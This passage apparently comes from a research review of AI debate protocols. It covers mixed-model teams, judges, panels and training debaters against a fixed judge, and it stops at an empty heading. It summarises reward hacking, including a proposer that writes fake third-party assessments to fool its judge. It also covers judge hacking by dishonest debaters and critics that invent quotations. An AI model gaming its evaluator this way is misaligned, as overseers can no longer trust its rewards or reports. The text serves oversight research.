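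Zhang and colleagues compared mixed teams with the average for the two models working alone, which was 72.5%. The better model working alone is a harder baseline. Their published scores for GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step, without debate, average 77.0%, slightly above the best mixed team. On the seven benchmarks where voting makes sense, a vote over repeated answers from GPT-4o-mini averaged 80.4%, and mixed Society of Minds averaged 80.0%. This comparison is slightly unfair to the mixed team, because Society of Minds doesn't tell the models to reason step by step, and adding that instruction improved mixed debate too. Still, these numbers don't show that a mixed debate beats the better of its two models.

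*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed teams with both the worst and the best uniform team, using models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from different developers. It tested three methods: LLM Debate, the usual cooperative procedure; DMAD, which gives each member a different way of reasoning; and Div-MAD, in which one agent argues against the other. Each score is an average over three datasets.

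| Method | Data | Worst uniform team | Mixed team | Best uniform team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Debate | text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| DMAD | text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Div-MAD | text | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| LLM Debate | images | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| DMAD | images | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| Div-MAD | images | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |

Only one mixed team beat the best uniform team. This result is the most relevant here because the team used Div-MAD, the only adversarial method, but it doesn't look reliable. In the benchmark's main results, a uniform Div-MAD team of Qwen2.5-VL-7B models averages 49.5% on the same three image datasets, so the mixed team has no real advantage.

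The mixed teams did score much closer to the best uniform team than to the worst. With LLM Debate on images, the three uniform teams average about 50% in the main results, so comparing the mixed team with that average would have credited mixing with 12 points. The mixed team's benefit is protection against picking the wrong model. This is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, but a mixed team can provide it without any model correcting another's mistakes.

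### The same models with and without discussion

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, asked whether discussion adds anything to a mixed team beyond what its members' independent answers contain. They sorted 19 small open models into strong, middle and weak tiers by solo accuracy, then built 80 three-model teams that covered all ten combinations of tiers equally. Each team debated for three rounds, producing nine answers per question. As a control, the same three models each answered independently three times, and the majority answer among the nine was used.

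The study also included teams with two or four different models, with one model appearing twice in each team. In total, 150 mixed teams debated, each answering 100 questions on each of four tasks: arithmetic, school mathematics, the MMLU exam and common-sense questions. The paper's figure of 230 teams seems to include 80 line-ups that only voted.

| Team | Number of teams | Debate | Vote | Difference in points |
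|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 80 | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.04 [−1.61, −0.52] |
| Two models, stronger one twice | 15 | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.68 [−5.33, −0.65] |
| Two models, weaker one twice | 15 | 79.8% | 81.4% | −1.63 [−4.62, 1.02] |
| Four models, strongest one twice | 20 | 91.9% | 91.8% | +0.04 [−0.39, 0.50] |
| Four models, weakest one twice | 20 | 90.5% | 90.0% | +0.56 [−0.34, 1.41] |

With three models, the vote again led on a second set of questions, by 0.93 points. Giving more weight to votes from more accurate models widened its lead to 1.35 points on both sets.

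Skill explains most of the differences between teams. In debate, all-strong teams averaged 93.7%, all-middle teams 87.0% and all-weak teams 75.6%. Debate significantly beat the vote only in all-strong teams, where the margin was 0.44 points, so the overall result may not hold for much more capable models.

Through discussion, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for uniform teams. The difference could come from mixing model families, but it could also come from skill, because the lone dissenter in a mixed team may be its strongest member. Even with these corrections, debate did not outperform a vote over the same number of independent answers.

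Weak and middling teams sometimes beat their best member's solo score by ten points or more, and in those cases voting gained more than debate (16.4 points against 13.5). Ferreira and colleagues conclude that pooling different small models is worthwhile but having them discuss their answers is not. The conclusion about pooling is less secure, because the solo score comes from a single answer. Llama-3.2-3B scored 26% on the common-sense questions with one answer and 69% when it voted over nine of its own answers, so repetition can produce a large gain without mixing models.

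The study's rule for mixing models prohibited only two models from the same developer and generation, so a team could still contain a Qwen3 and a Qwen3.5 model. Some long debates also exceeded the amount of text that a model could read, which left its final answers blank. In the single-model debates, reruns to correct this error shrank an apparent deficit from 1.84 points to 0.06. The paper reports that its headline numbers use corrected runs, but its list of reruns covers only the five affected models, and its mixed-team results are not labeled as corrected. The three-model deficit is only about a point, so those results are worth checking for blank answers too.

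Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested more directly whether mixing model families helps, by combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B on 250 questions. The correlation between the members' correct answers fell by 0.175, but the accuracy of their vote rose by only 0.3 points. Lower correlation helps a vote only when the new member is right on questions the others get wrong, and a member can also lower the correlation by being wrong where the others are right.

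### Controls for a mixed team

These studies suggest four comparisons for any claim that mixing helps.

| Comparison | What could otherwise explain the gain |
|---|---|
| Every member alone | One strong member supplied the right answers |
| A uniform team of each member | The protocol helps the better model just as much without mixing |
| A vote over the same models' first answers | Pooling the models was enough, with no discussion |
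| A vote over the same models at equal compute | The team simply produced more answers |

A vote over the first-round answers requires no extra runs, since those answers are already in the debate logs, and it shows whether discussion changes the outcome. In ten of Ferreira and colleagues' teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% after the first round to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed about level through the fifth round, so discussion did help. The equal-compute vote shows whether the same compute would have helped as much without discussion.

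Equal compute can mean an equal number of answers or an equal number of tokens, and the difference is large because debaters have to reread one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent answers that cost as many tokens as one debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of debaters, T is the number of rounds, and r is the fraction of tokens in a single call that belong to the answer rather than the prompt. The formula assumes that each debater rereads only the previous round. For three debaters, three rounds and r = 0.5, k is 9 + 6 = 15, so a nine-answer vote uses too few tokens to be an equal-token control.

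This doesn't undermine the deficits in the table above, because a vote that wins with fewer tokens is enough to show that debate wasn't worth the extra tokens. A claim that debate wins, however, needs a comparison with a vote that uses at least as many tokens. The study's largest gain for debate, 2.8 points on MMLU for four-model teams with the weakest member repeated, doesn't meet that standard, because those teams had a 15-answer control and the formula gives 35 answers at r = 0.5.

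### Mixed debaters before a judge

Mixed debaters have to exchange sides, and the log-odds model of the same-family bonus λ shows how much depends on it. Let t be the advantage of defending the right answer and s be how much more persuasive debater A is than debater B. With a judge from A's family,

- judge accuracy when A defends the right answer = σ(t + s + λ)
- judge accuracy when B defends the right answer = σ(t − s − λ)

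λ changes sign if the judge is from B's family and is zero if the judge is from neither family. The table uses illustrative values of t = 1, s = 1 and λ = 0.2.

| Judge | A defends the right answer | B defends the right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From neither family | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% |
| From A's family | 90.0% | 45.0% | 67.5% |
| From B's family | 85.8% | 55.0% | 70.4% |

If the debaters don't swap sides, the same judge could look excellent or no better than chance, depending on which side each debater argues. Swapping sides fixes this, but it doesn't remove the judge's bias. The judge from B's family has the highest average only because its preference for B offsets some of A's extra skill. An experimenter who chose that judge would credit the mixed team with 1.4 points that come from favouritism. A judge from a third family avoids this, unless it prefers one debater's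 style for some other reason.

Even with a neutral judge, the mixed debate does worse than self-play, which would give 73.1% for either model under the same assumptions. The loss comes entirely from unequal skill and could easily hide a benefit from different training, so the debaters should be about equally persuasive before anyone compares a mixed debate with each model's self-play.

Double consultancy with the same two models is the counterpart of the vote. If the judge is just as accurate under that protocol as under debate, the exchange between the families has not improved the judge's accuracy.

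### Critics from another family

When one model proposes a solution and another assesses it, the natural role for a model from a second family is the critic. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) made a similar substitution in cooperative debate in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. They started with three copies of Llama 3.1 70B debating 262 hard mathematics problems, then replaced one copy with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

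In the uniform team, models changed their answers in 12% of cases after the first exchange, and 89% of those changes were to a wrong answer. With the outsider present, they changed their answers in 42% of cases, and only 35% of the changes were to a wrong answer. By the last round, the team with the outsider had an accuracy of 71%, compared with 42% for the uniform team.

The improvement is large, but the new member may just be better at mathematics. The comparison doesn't include a team of three gpt-oss models, or a more skilled member from the Llama family. The same substitution helped a team of GPT-4.1 models much less, lowering the share of harmful changes from 74% to 59%. Either a smaller skill gap or a smaller difference in the models' mistakes could explain the weaker effect. The experiment shows that models can learn from an outsider's solution, but it has no judge, so it doesn't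 show that a weaker judge can tell when an outsider's criticism is right.

A test before a judge would use two families, A and B, in both roles, with a judge from a third. Let F(A, B) be the judge's macro-F1 when A proposes and B criticises. Then

cross-family effect = ½[F(A, B) + F(B, A)] − ½[F(A, A) + F(B, B)]

The cross-family effect is the average score of the two mixed pairings minus the average score of the two same-family pairings. Each family proposes once and criticises once in each average, so a general advantage in either role cancels. Suppose that, with the proposer listed first, F(A, A) is 70, F(A, B) is 74, F(B, A) is 76 and F(B, B) is 72. The mixed pairings average 75 and the same-family pairings average 71, so the effect is 4 points. An experimenter who only replaced A's critic with B's would also have seen a 4-point gain, but couldn't have told whether B was a better critic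 or merely a different one.

Both critics should assess the same saved solutions. The cancellation also assumes that a critic's skill has about the same effect whichever proposer it faces. This assumption can fail if one family's solutions contain errors that any critic would catch. Matching the critics' solo scores on each proposer's solutions would reduce that risk.

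## Changing the judge: other models, panels and people

Changing the judge takes much less work than changing a debater, because a new judge can read existing debates. It can also make a large difference. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about artificial logic problems, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use this. A more careful judge could have reached the right verdict from the same text. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. Half of those errors involved ambiguous questions, which a new judge wouldn't fix.

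### Reusing saved debates

Suppose that judges J and J′ both read the same n saved debates. Let Y_J(t) be 1 if J picks the right answer in debate t, and 0 otherwise. Then

judge effect = (1/n) × [sum over t of (Y_J′(t) − Y_J(t))]

Both judges read exactly the same words, so the debaters' skill and luck can't contribute to the difference.

Giving saved transcripts to a new judge works only if the original judge never asked the debaters questions. Khan and colleagues ran static debates, in which the judge only reads, and interactive ones, in which the judge can ask questions. A second judge reading an interactive debate would see answers to someone else's questions. The problem is worse in consultancy, where the judge's questions are often the only challenge the consultant faces. Elasky and colleagues' consultant takes no questions, so they could give a new judge the saved consultancies as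 well as the saved debates.

A similar problem arises when a model has picked drafts to persuade the first judge, because the new judge then reads arguments aimed at a different judge. Each judge also needs to give solo verdicts first, as in the audit for shared errors.

### Eight models and 507 people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues gave one set of debates to people and to eight models. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The debates covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, with ten subtopics each. In one debate about supersonic aircraft, one debater argued that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, while the other argued that the government had only funded exploratory research, then dropped it as unviable. Each debater had three turns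 of up to 100 words and saw only the earlier rounds. The team prepared every debate in both argument orders, for a total of 200 transcripts.

Each of the 507 people took part in one condition and first chose between the two statements without help. In the main condition, 92 people then read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way.

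This group started unusually low, since the other groups began at between 50% and 52%. Another 232 people read debates and gave a verdict before joining a group discussion. Across all participants, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is smaller but more reliable, with a standard error of just under 3 points.

In the consultancy condition, the accuracy of 80 people fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The direct evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than these changes suggest, because debate's 9-point advantage in final accuracy has a standard error of about 8 points.

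The table compares the 92 people with the five commercial models, which judged without any planted beliefs (explained below).

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.30% | 57.61% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
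| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant (p = .044), though Claude Sonnet 4's decline came close (p = .068). Both p-values are probably too small, because the tests count the two orders of a debate as separate cases even though both use the same question. Comparing the two judges gives stronger evidence, since their changes differ by about 12 points, with a standard error of roughly 3 points, or 4 if the two orders count as one case. The choice of judge can therefore affect whether the same debates seem to help or to harm.

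All three small open models were less accurate after the debates. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 68.2% to 58.6%, Llama-3.1-8B from 74.4% to 62.8%, and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Only Gemma's decline was significant. Argument order explains much of the drop. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. If this gap comes from debates in which Llama chose the first argument regardless of its content, Llama was right in about 72% of the other debates, close to its original accuracy. The same calculation for Gemma gives only 46%, so Gemma had trouble judging the arguments themselves.

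### Comparing people with models fairly

The paper's title contrasts people with weaker models, but people started with many mistakes to correct and few right answers to lose, while the commercial models started with the reverse. The results look less favourable to people when expressed as shares. People corrected a smaller share of their mistakes than GPT-5.2 did, and lost about as large a share of their right answers as Claude Sonnet 4 did.

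If people had started at 85% and kept the same rates, they would have gained 0.35 × 15 = 5.3 points from corrections and lost 0.105 × 85 = 8.9 points of right answers, so debate would have made them less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4, starting at 41.3% with its own rates, would have gained about 6 points. These estimates are rough because the counts are small and the questions that stump a strong model are probably harder than the ones people guess wrong. Still, a large part of the contrast could come from the difference in starting accuracy.

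The researchers tried to even out the starting points by instructing a model to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. With half the beliefs false, the commercial models started between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised GPT-4o by 7.1 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.9, both significant gains, but made little difference to the other three.

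But planting a false belief in a model may not reproduce what happens when a person is mistaken. The judge is instructed to answer authentically from the assigned viewpoint, but also to revise it if the debate gives strong enough reasons. A judge that sticks to a false answer may just be following the first instruction. The clearest case is GPT-5.2, which was right 90.4% of the time after the debates when it had no planted belief. With a false one, its accuracy fell from 16.7% before the debates to 5.6% after. The debates and the model's knowledge were the same in both cases, so the prompt must have made the difference. People who held the false general belief, and had no instructions to stay in character, improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, though that change was not significant by itself.

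The experiment can't show a family effect either. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only judge from the debaters' own family, so anything unusual about its verdicts could come from its family or from some other trait. Both debaters are also copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so any same-family preference should roughly cancel out. The paper suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in ability to learn from them, but GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as Claude Sonnet 4 before the debates and did benefit from them.

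### Panels of model judges

Carro's team also tested panels of three and seven judges. Some judges had a planted true belief and the rest a false one, with one group or the other in the majority by a single judge. The uniform panels were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The mixed panels drew on all five commercial models, and each judge also received a persona with a religion, race, gender, political affiliation and disability status. The judges read the debate separately, gave a verdict, then discussed it for three rounds.

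| Seven-judge panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50.54% | 50.94% | 48.09% |
| Mixed | 61.26% | 58.26% | 64.29% |

Discussion significantly raised the mixed panels' accuracy by 6 points and lowered the uniform panels' accuracy by about 3 points, a nonsignificant change. However, the mixed panels had lost 3 points while reading the debate, so half of their gain only recovered that loss.

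The paper acknowledges that the personas changed along with the models, so the gain can't be attributed to either alone. The starting accuracies suggest that the personas mattered. When the same five models judged individually with planted beliefs, they averaged 52% before the debates, so panels mixing them should start at about the same level. The mixed panels started about nine points higher, probably because the personas weakened the planted beliefs. To separate the two factors, the team would need to test mixed panels without personas and panels of Claude copies with them.

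Discussion in the uniform panels mostly produced conformity. In three-judge panels, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, against 8.2% for the majority. Outnumbered judges with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong answer (25.8% against 17.7%). In mixed panels this pattern reversed, though the reversal was statistically clear only with seven judges. Requiring panels to agree worsened results, with uniform three-judge panels falling from 49.0% to 44.0%.

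Voting without discussion avoids conformity, but the team didn't try it with mixed panels. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) combined votes from different models on a simpler task. Its 16 small judges were given the reference answer and marked solutions as right or wrong, with no debate to read. The researchers formed all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4.

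If the members of that jury had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been correct about 97% of the time. Laddha and colleagues attribute the jury's lower accuracy to shared errors, which also made Kohli's nine judges equivalent to about two independent ones.

The result is weaker evidence against mixed juries than it looks. The five best judges were three Phi models and two Qwen models, so no jury had members from three separate families, and two members from the same family could always outvote the third. The software that graded the verdicts could also misread an answer's formatting, which would look like an error shared by the whole jury.

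Laddha and colleagues also had judges discuss their verdicts. Their best team of different models scored 84.52%, which was 3.29 points lower than its strongest member scored alone. So although discussion helped Carro's mixed panels, it may not help on other tasks.

Disagreement isn't proof of useful diversity either, because judges that often disagree may just be unreliable. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a jury of models to score 60 debates between different models. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions, and the paper based its main conclusions on other evidence.

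Majority voting worked better with people. Carro's team grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 sets of three and took each set's majority verdict. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting votes by confidence raised it to 65.3%. The pooled readers were individually right 58.6% of the time, and independent judges with that accuracy would reach 62.8% by majority vote. The observed 62.5% is close to that, but with only 72 groups its standard error is nearly 6 points, so it is also consistent with judges who all make the same mistakes. When people discussed the debates, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

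### People as the outside judge

People can serve as outside judges when every available model might share the debaters' habits, because people don't belong to any model family. But they have their own blind spots, and they aren't completely neutral, since developers train many models on human ratings, which can make a debater's style more appealing to people.

Michael and colleagues sorted their human judges' mistakes by cause, allowing more than one cause per mistake. In 38% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and in 25% the judge had ended the debate after one round. Khan and colleagues found that inattention contributed to 25% of the human errors in their debates. Their human judges also varied less in accuracy with debate than with consultancy, so the choice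 of human judge matters less under debate.

Liu and colleagues used their detective-story debates to test whether a debater can exploit such weaknesses on purpose. In each of the four stories, one side accuses the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Over six turns, each side reconstructs the scene, argues its case and rebuts the other. Both sides must keep to the facts of the story, which the judge hasn't read. In most versions, one side also uses one of four rhetorical tricks:

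- **Anchoring:** it treats one early fact as the standard for everything that follows.
- **Fallacies:** it uses faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a straw man.
- **Jargon:** it describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic language.
- **Verbosity:** it adds a second supporting reason and more detail.

Each story had one plain version and two variants for every combination of trick and side, which made 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Each of the 369 people judged one of them. To estimate the effect, the team set X to 1 when side A used a trick, −1 when side B did and 0 when neither did, then fitted

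log-odds that a person picks A = α + βX

The estimate of β was 0.366, which corresponds to the 8.6-point shift towards whichever side used a trick (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). Verbosity had the largest separate estimate, and the other three tricks ranged from 7.1 to 9.2 points. None of the four estimates was significant alone, and the experiment was too small to show whether some tricks work better than others.

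The true and false sides used the tricks equally often, so the shift didn't lower average accuracy in this experiment. If only the dishonest debater used them, the shift would lower accuracy by roughly those 8.6 points. The judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, hardly better than guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

People who recognised a trick were no better at finding the culprit. The 88 who correctly named the side using it picked that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who judged a manipulated debate, presumably because they had become more sceptical of that side whether or not it was telling the truth. People also reported noticing bias in 49% of the plain debates, which contained no trick, and in 55% of the manipulated ones.

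The team also had six models judge the plain debates. People were right in 24 of 32 cases when the true side spoke first and 13 of 40 when it spoke second, while the models were right in 5 of 12 and 8 of 12. The two stories in which the true side spoke first were therefore not easier for models, which makes it more likely that people really do favour the first speaker. With only four stories the evidence is thin, but it suggests that people and models fail on different debates, which would be a reason to use both as judges.

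Confidence is a poor guide to which people to trust. In Carro's experiment, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the most confident people were right less than half the time. Giving confident judges more weight helped in the first experiment, but probably would not have helped in the second.

### Steering a debate towards the judge's mistakes

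Most of these experiments measure how well a judge does on average, on questions that the researchers chose. In a recursive debate, however, the debaters split a disputed claim into smaller ones and the judge rules on only one of them, so a dishonest debater can try to steer the argument towards a claim that the judge will get wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, argue that systematic judge errors can let a dishonest debater win this way. They call this judge hacking and propose juries of different judges as a possible remedy. Carro's team designed their panels partly to test that proposal.

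An invented example shows how a small error rate can become a large one. Suppose that a judge is reliably wrong about 2% of claims, and that a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 50 claims. If the judge's errors fall on claims at random, the chance that at least one of the 50 is in the debater's favour is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%

The judge is 98% accurate on a random claim, yet the dishonest debater can win nearly two thirds of the debates.

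If a jury of three whose errors are unrelated replaces the judge, a majority is wrong about only 0.12% of claims, and the chance that the debater can reach one of them falls to about 6%. If all three jurors are wrong about the same claims, the chance stays at 64%. The benefit of a jury therefore depends on how much its members' blind spots differ, and adding copies of the same judge has no benefit.

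An earlier theoretical paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), left open whether debate fails gracefully as a judge departs from the ideal, though in the example it doesn't. The paper also separates predictable errors of this kind from manipulation, such as bribing or coercing the judge, which a jury might not prevent.

Carro's experiment gives some evidence on the questions Voudouris and colleagues raise about juries. Weighting votes by confidence worked well for people, and discussion helped only the mixed panels of models. Discussion with two models didn't significantly improve a person's accuracy. But the debaters argued for assigned statements and couldn't target a juror's weak point, so the results describe average cases rather than worst cases.

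In a direct test, the dishonest debater would choose which of several claims the judge must rule on, and could study each judge's past verdicts before choosing. The experimenter would then compare accuracy on the chosen claims with accuracy on randomly picked claims for a single judge, a jury of its copies, and a jury of models from different families. If the mixed jury is no more accurate than the single judge on the chosen claims, its members share mistakes that a dishonest debater can exploit, even if they come from different developers.

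## Training debaters against a fixed judge

Training can find a judge's weak points by trial and error, even if the debater never sees the judge's past verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many arguments, the judge scores them, and the model's weights shift towards whatever scored well. A judge's preference for confident prose distorts the results by a fixed amount if the debater's weights stay fixed, but if the judge supplies the reward, the debater's prose can become more confident with every update. A protocol can then look good because its rules happen to stop debaters from exploiting the weaknesses of the one judge used in training.

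Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which weaknesses a model finds first. They trained a small Qwen model against seven judges that marked answers to mathematics problems, with no debate. Each judge sometimes accepted certain kinds of worthless answer. Before training, the team calculated how many rewards each kind would earn:

exposure = (answers per training step) × (share of answers with the flaw) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

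With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge half the time is rewarded about 2.6 times, compared with about 0.5 times for a flaw that appears in 0.2% of answers and fools the judge 95% of the time. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it started with the flaw with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs.

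A judge's exposure to exploitation depends on both the model and the judge, so replacing either one can change which flaw the model exploits. A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of whether models will exploit it. In one study, researchers trained the same three starting models against each of two related judges on hard problems. The models exploited the more accurate judge (97.9%) in all three runs and the less accurate one (93.3%) in one. The researchers had planted the flaws in the starting models because the flaws were otherwise too rare for exploitation to begin within 300 steps. The study therefore shows which flaw a model exploits first, but not how common exploitation is.

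### One model as proposer and critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters on competition mathematics. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and this experiment is separate from the 2024 comparison by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues.) One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both roles, with the same weights and different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team never updated. Each debate went like this:

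1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight accept the answer, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

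The baseline leaves out the critic. It resembles open consultancy but adds the training that Roger's proposal required and earlier experiments lacked. A third condition replaces the judge with the known answers, which gives a rough upper bound on performance. The other two use the known answers only for evaluation.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
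| Judge, after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. After the peak, the baseline's accuracy fell as its reward kept rising, while debate's accuracy levelled off. Kenton and colleagues consider this difference more important than the two-point lead. Someone without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training the baseline, and might well end up with a model from far past its peak.

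The baseline proposer learned to address the judge instead of solving the problem. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers included text that posed as someone else's assessment of the solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate's stability could come partly from training the proposer less at each step. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline's, because training two players at once was otherwise unstable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. At the same step, the debate proposer had therefore had less chance to learn to exploit the judge. This is unlikely to explain the higher peak, but it could explain some of the delay in hacking. A baseline trained at the same low rate, for enough steps to match the training the debate proposer's solutions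 received, would show whether it does.

### Measuring judge hacking

A rising reward doesn't show whether the proposer is solving more problems or misleading the judge more often. Kenton and colleagues therefore tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth. Let TP be the number of right solutions that the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. Let FP be the number of wrong solutions that it accepts and TN the number it rejects. Then

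MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. In this invented example, the proposer gets 700 of 1,000 problems right both early and late in training:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 630 of 700 | 690 of 700 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 60 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
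| Proposer's average reward | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Judge accuracy | 87% | 75% |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The reward rises by a third even though the proposer solves no more problems. The coefficient also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can detect hacking by either side.

However, the MCC can fall without any hacking. If the early judge kept the same error rates but the proposer now solved 950 problems, the coefficient would drop to 0.45 because so few wrong solutions remained. This effect is small in the Gemini experiment, where a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75% would lower this invented judge's MCC by only about 0.02. The remaining wrong solutions may also be subtler, and so harder to judge even without hacking. Researchers should report the two error rates alongside the MCC and read a sample of the solutions that fooled the judge.

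### Rules fitted to one judge

The debates worked only with a limit on the critic's visible text. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge had the common bias toward longer text. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in such runs. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

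The successful protocol therefore includes a rule that the team added after seeing how this judge failed. A judge with another weakness, such as deference to technical language, might need a different rule. The tight limit may also suppress useful criticism. In a fair comparison between judges, the experimenters would have equal time to adjust the rules for each one. Otherwise, the judge they used during development has an advantage.

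The critic's instructions mattered much less. One version told it to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, both critics behaved in the same adversarial way, because only the reward still affected their behavior. Similarly, when the team instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but reached a similar peak.

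Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge, without changing the underlying model, by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the baseline failed faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer rebut the critic helped more. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the rebuttal didn't help. The best number of turns therefore depended on the judge's ability, even when the underlying model was the same.

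Some of the weakened judge's improvement came from debates in which the critic often invented quotations or errors and the proposer's rebuttals became more combative. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic in principle because only the proposer's first answer matters once training ends. That is reasonable as long as the judge still rewards right answers more often than wrong ones despite the critic's false accusations.

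The judge may limit how much a critic can contribute. In a separate test, the team trained only the critic, using known answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. A more persuadable judge might have raised debate's peak, or made the critic's tricks more effective.

The experiment uses one judge model, from the same developer as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues caution that the judge and debaters have similar architectures and training data, and that a human supervising a superhuman system could fail in different ways. They also point out that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make this similarity realistic. That is a good reason to study related models, but the result may not hold for unrelated ones.

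### Fixed critics from outside

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues replaced the trained critic with fixed models that they accessed through an API. These debates did no better than the baseline, and some did worse. They conclude that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. But the replacement also changed which model was the critic, so the conclusion needs at least one more condition:

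| Critic | Fixed | Trained with the proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the proposer | missing | main experiment |
| Another model | preliminary runs | missing |

If a fixed copy of the starting model also failed as a critic, joint training would probably explain debate's success. If the copy worked, the outside critics may have been worse at finding errors or at persuading Flash Lite.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, has some evidence about the missing condition from an experiment that imitates training without changing any weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The group simulated training the proposer by picking the solution that the judge rated highest from a growing number of samples, and simulated training the critic by picking the most damaging critique.

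On programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding an unselected critique from the same model reversed this, and using the best of ten critiques instead made no significant difference. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges. This suggests that a fixed critic can be enough, at least under mild selection pressure.

The main results cover only 28 questions, though, and selection can only choose among answers the model already writes. During a long training run, the proposer can learn new ways to get past a critic that never changes. Both findings could therefore be right, with a fixed critic helping at first and failing later. An experiment could test this by training the proposer with a fixed copy of itself as critic and measuring accuracy throughout.

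### An experiment where hacking got worse

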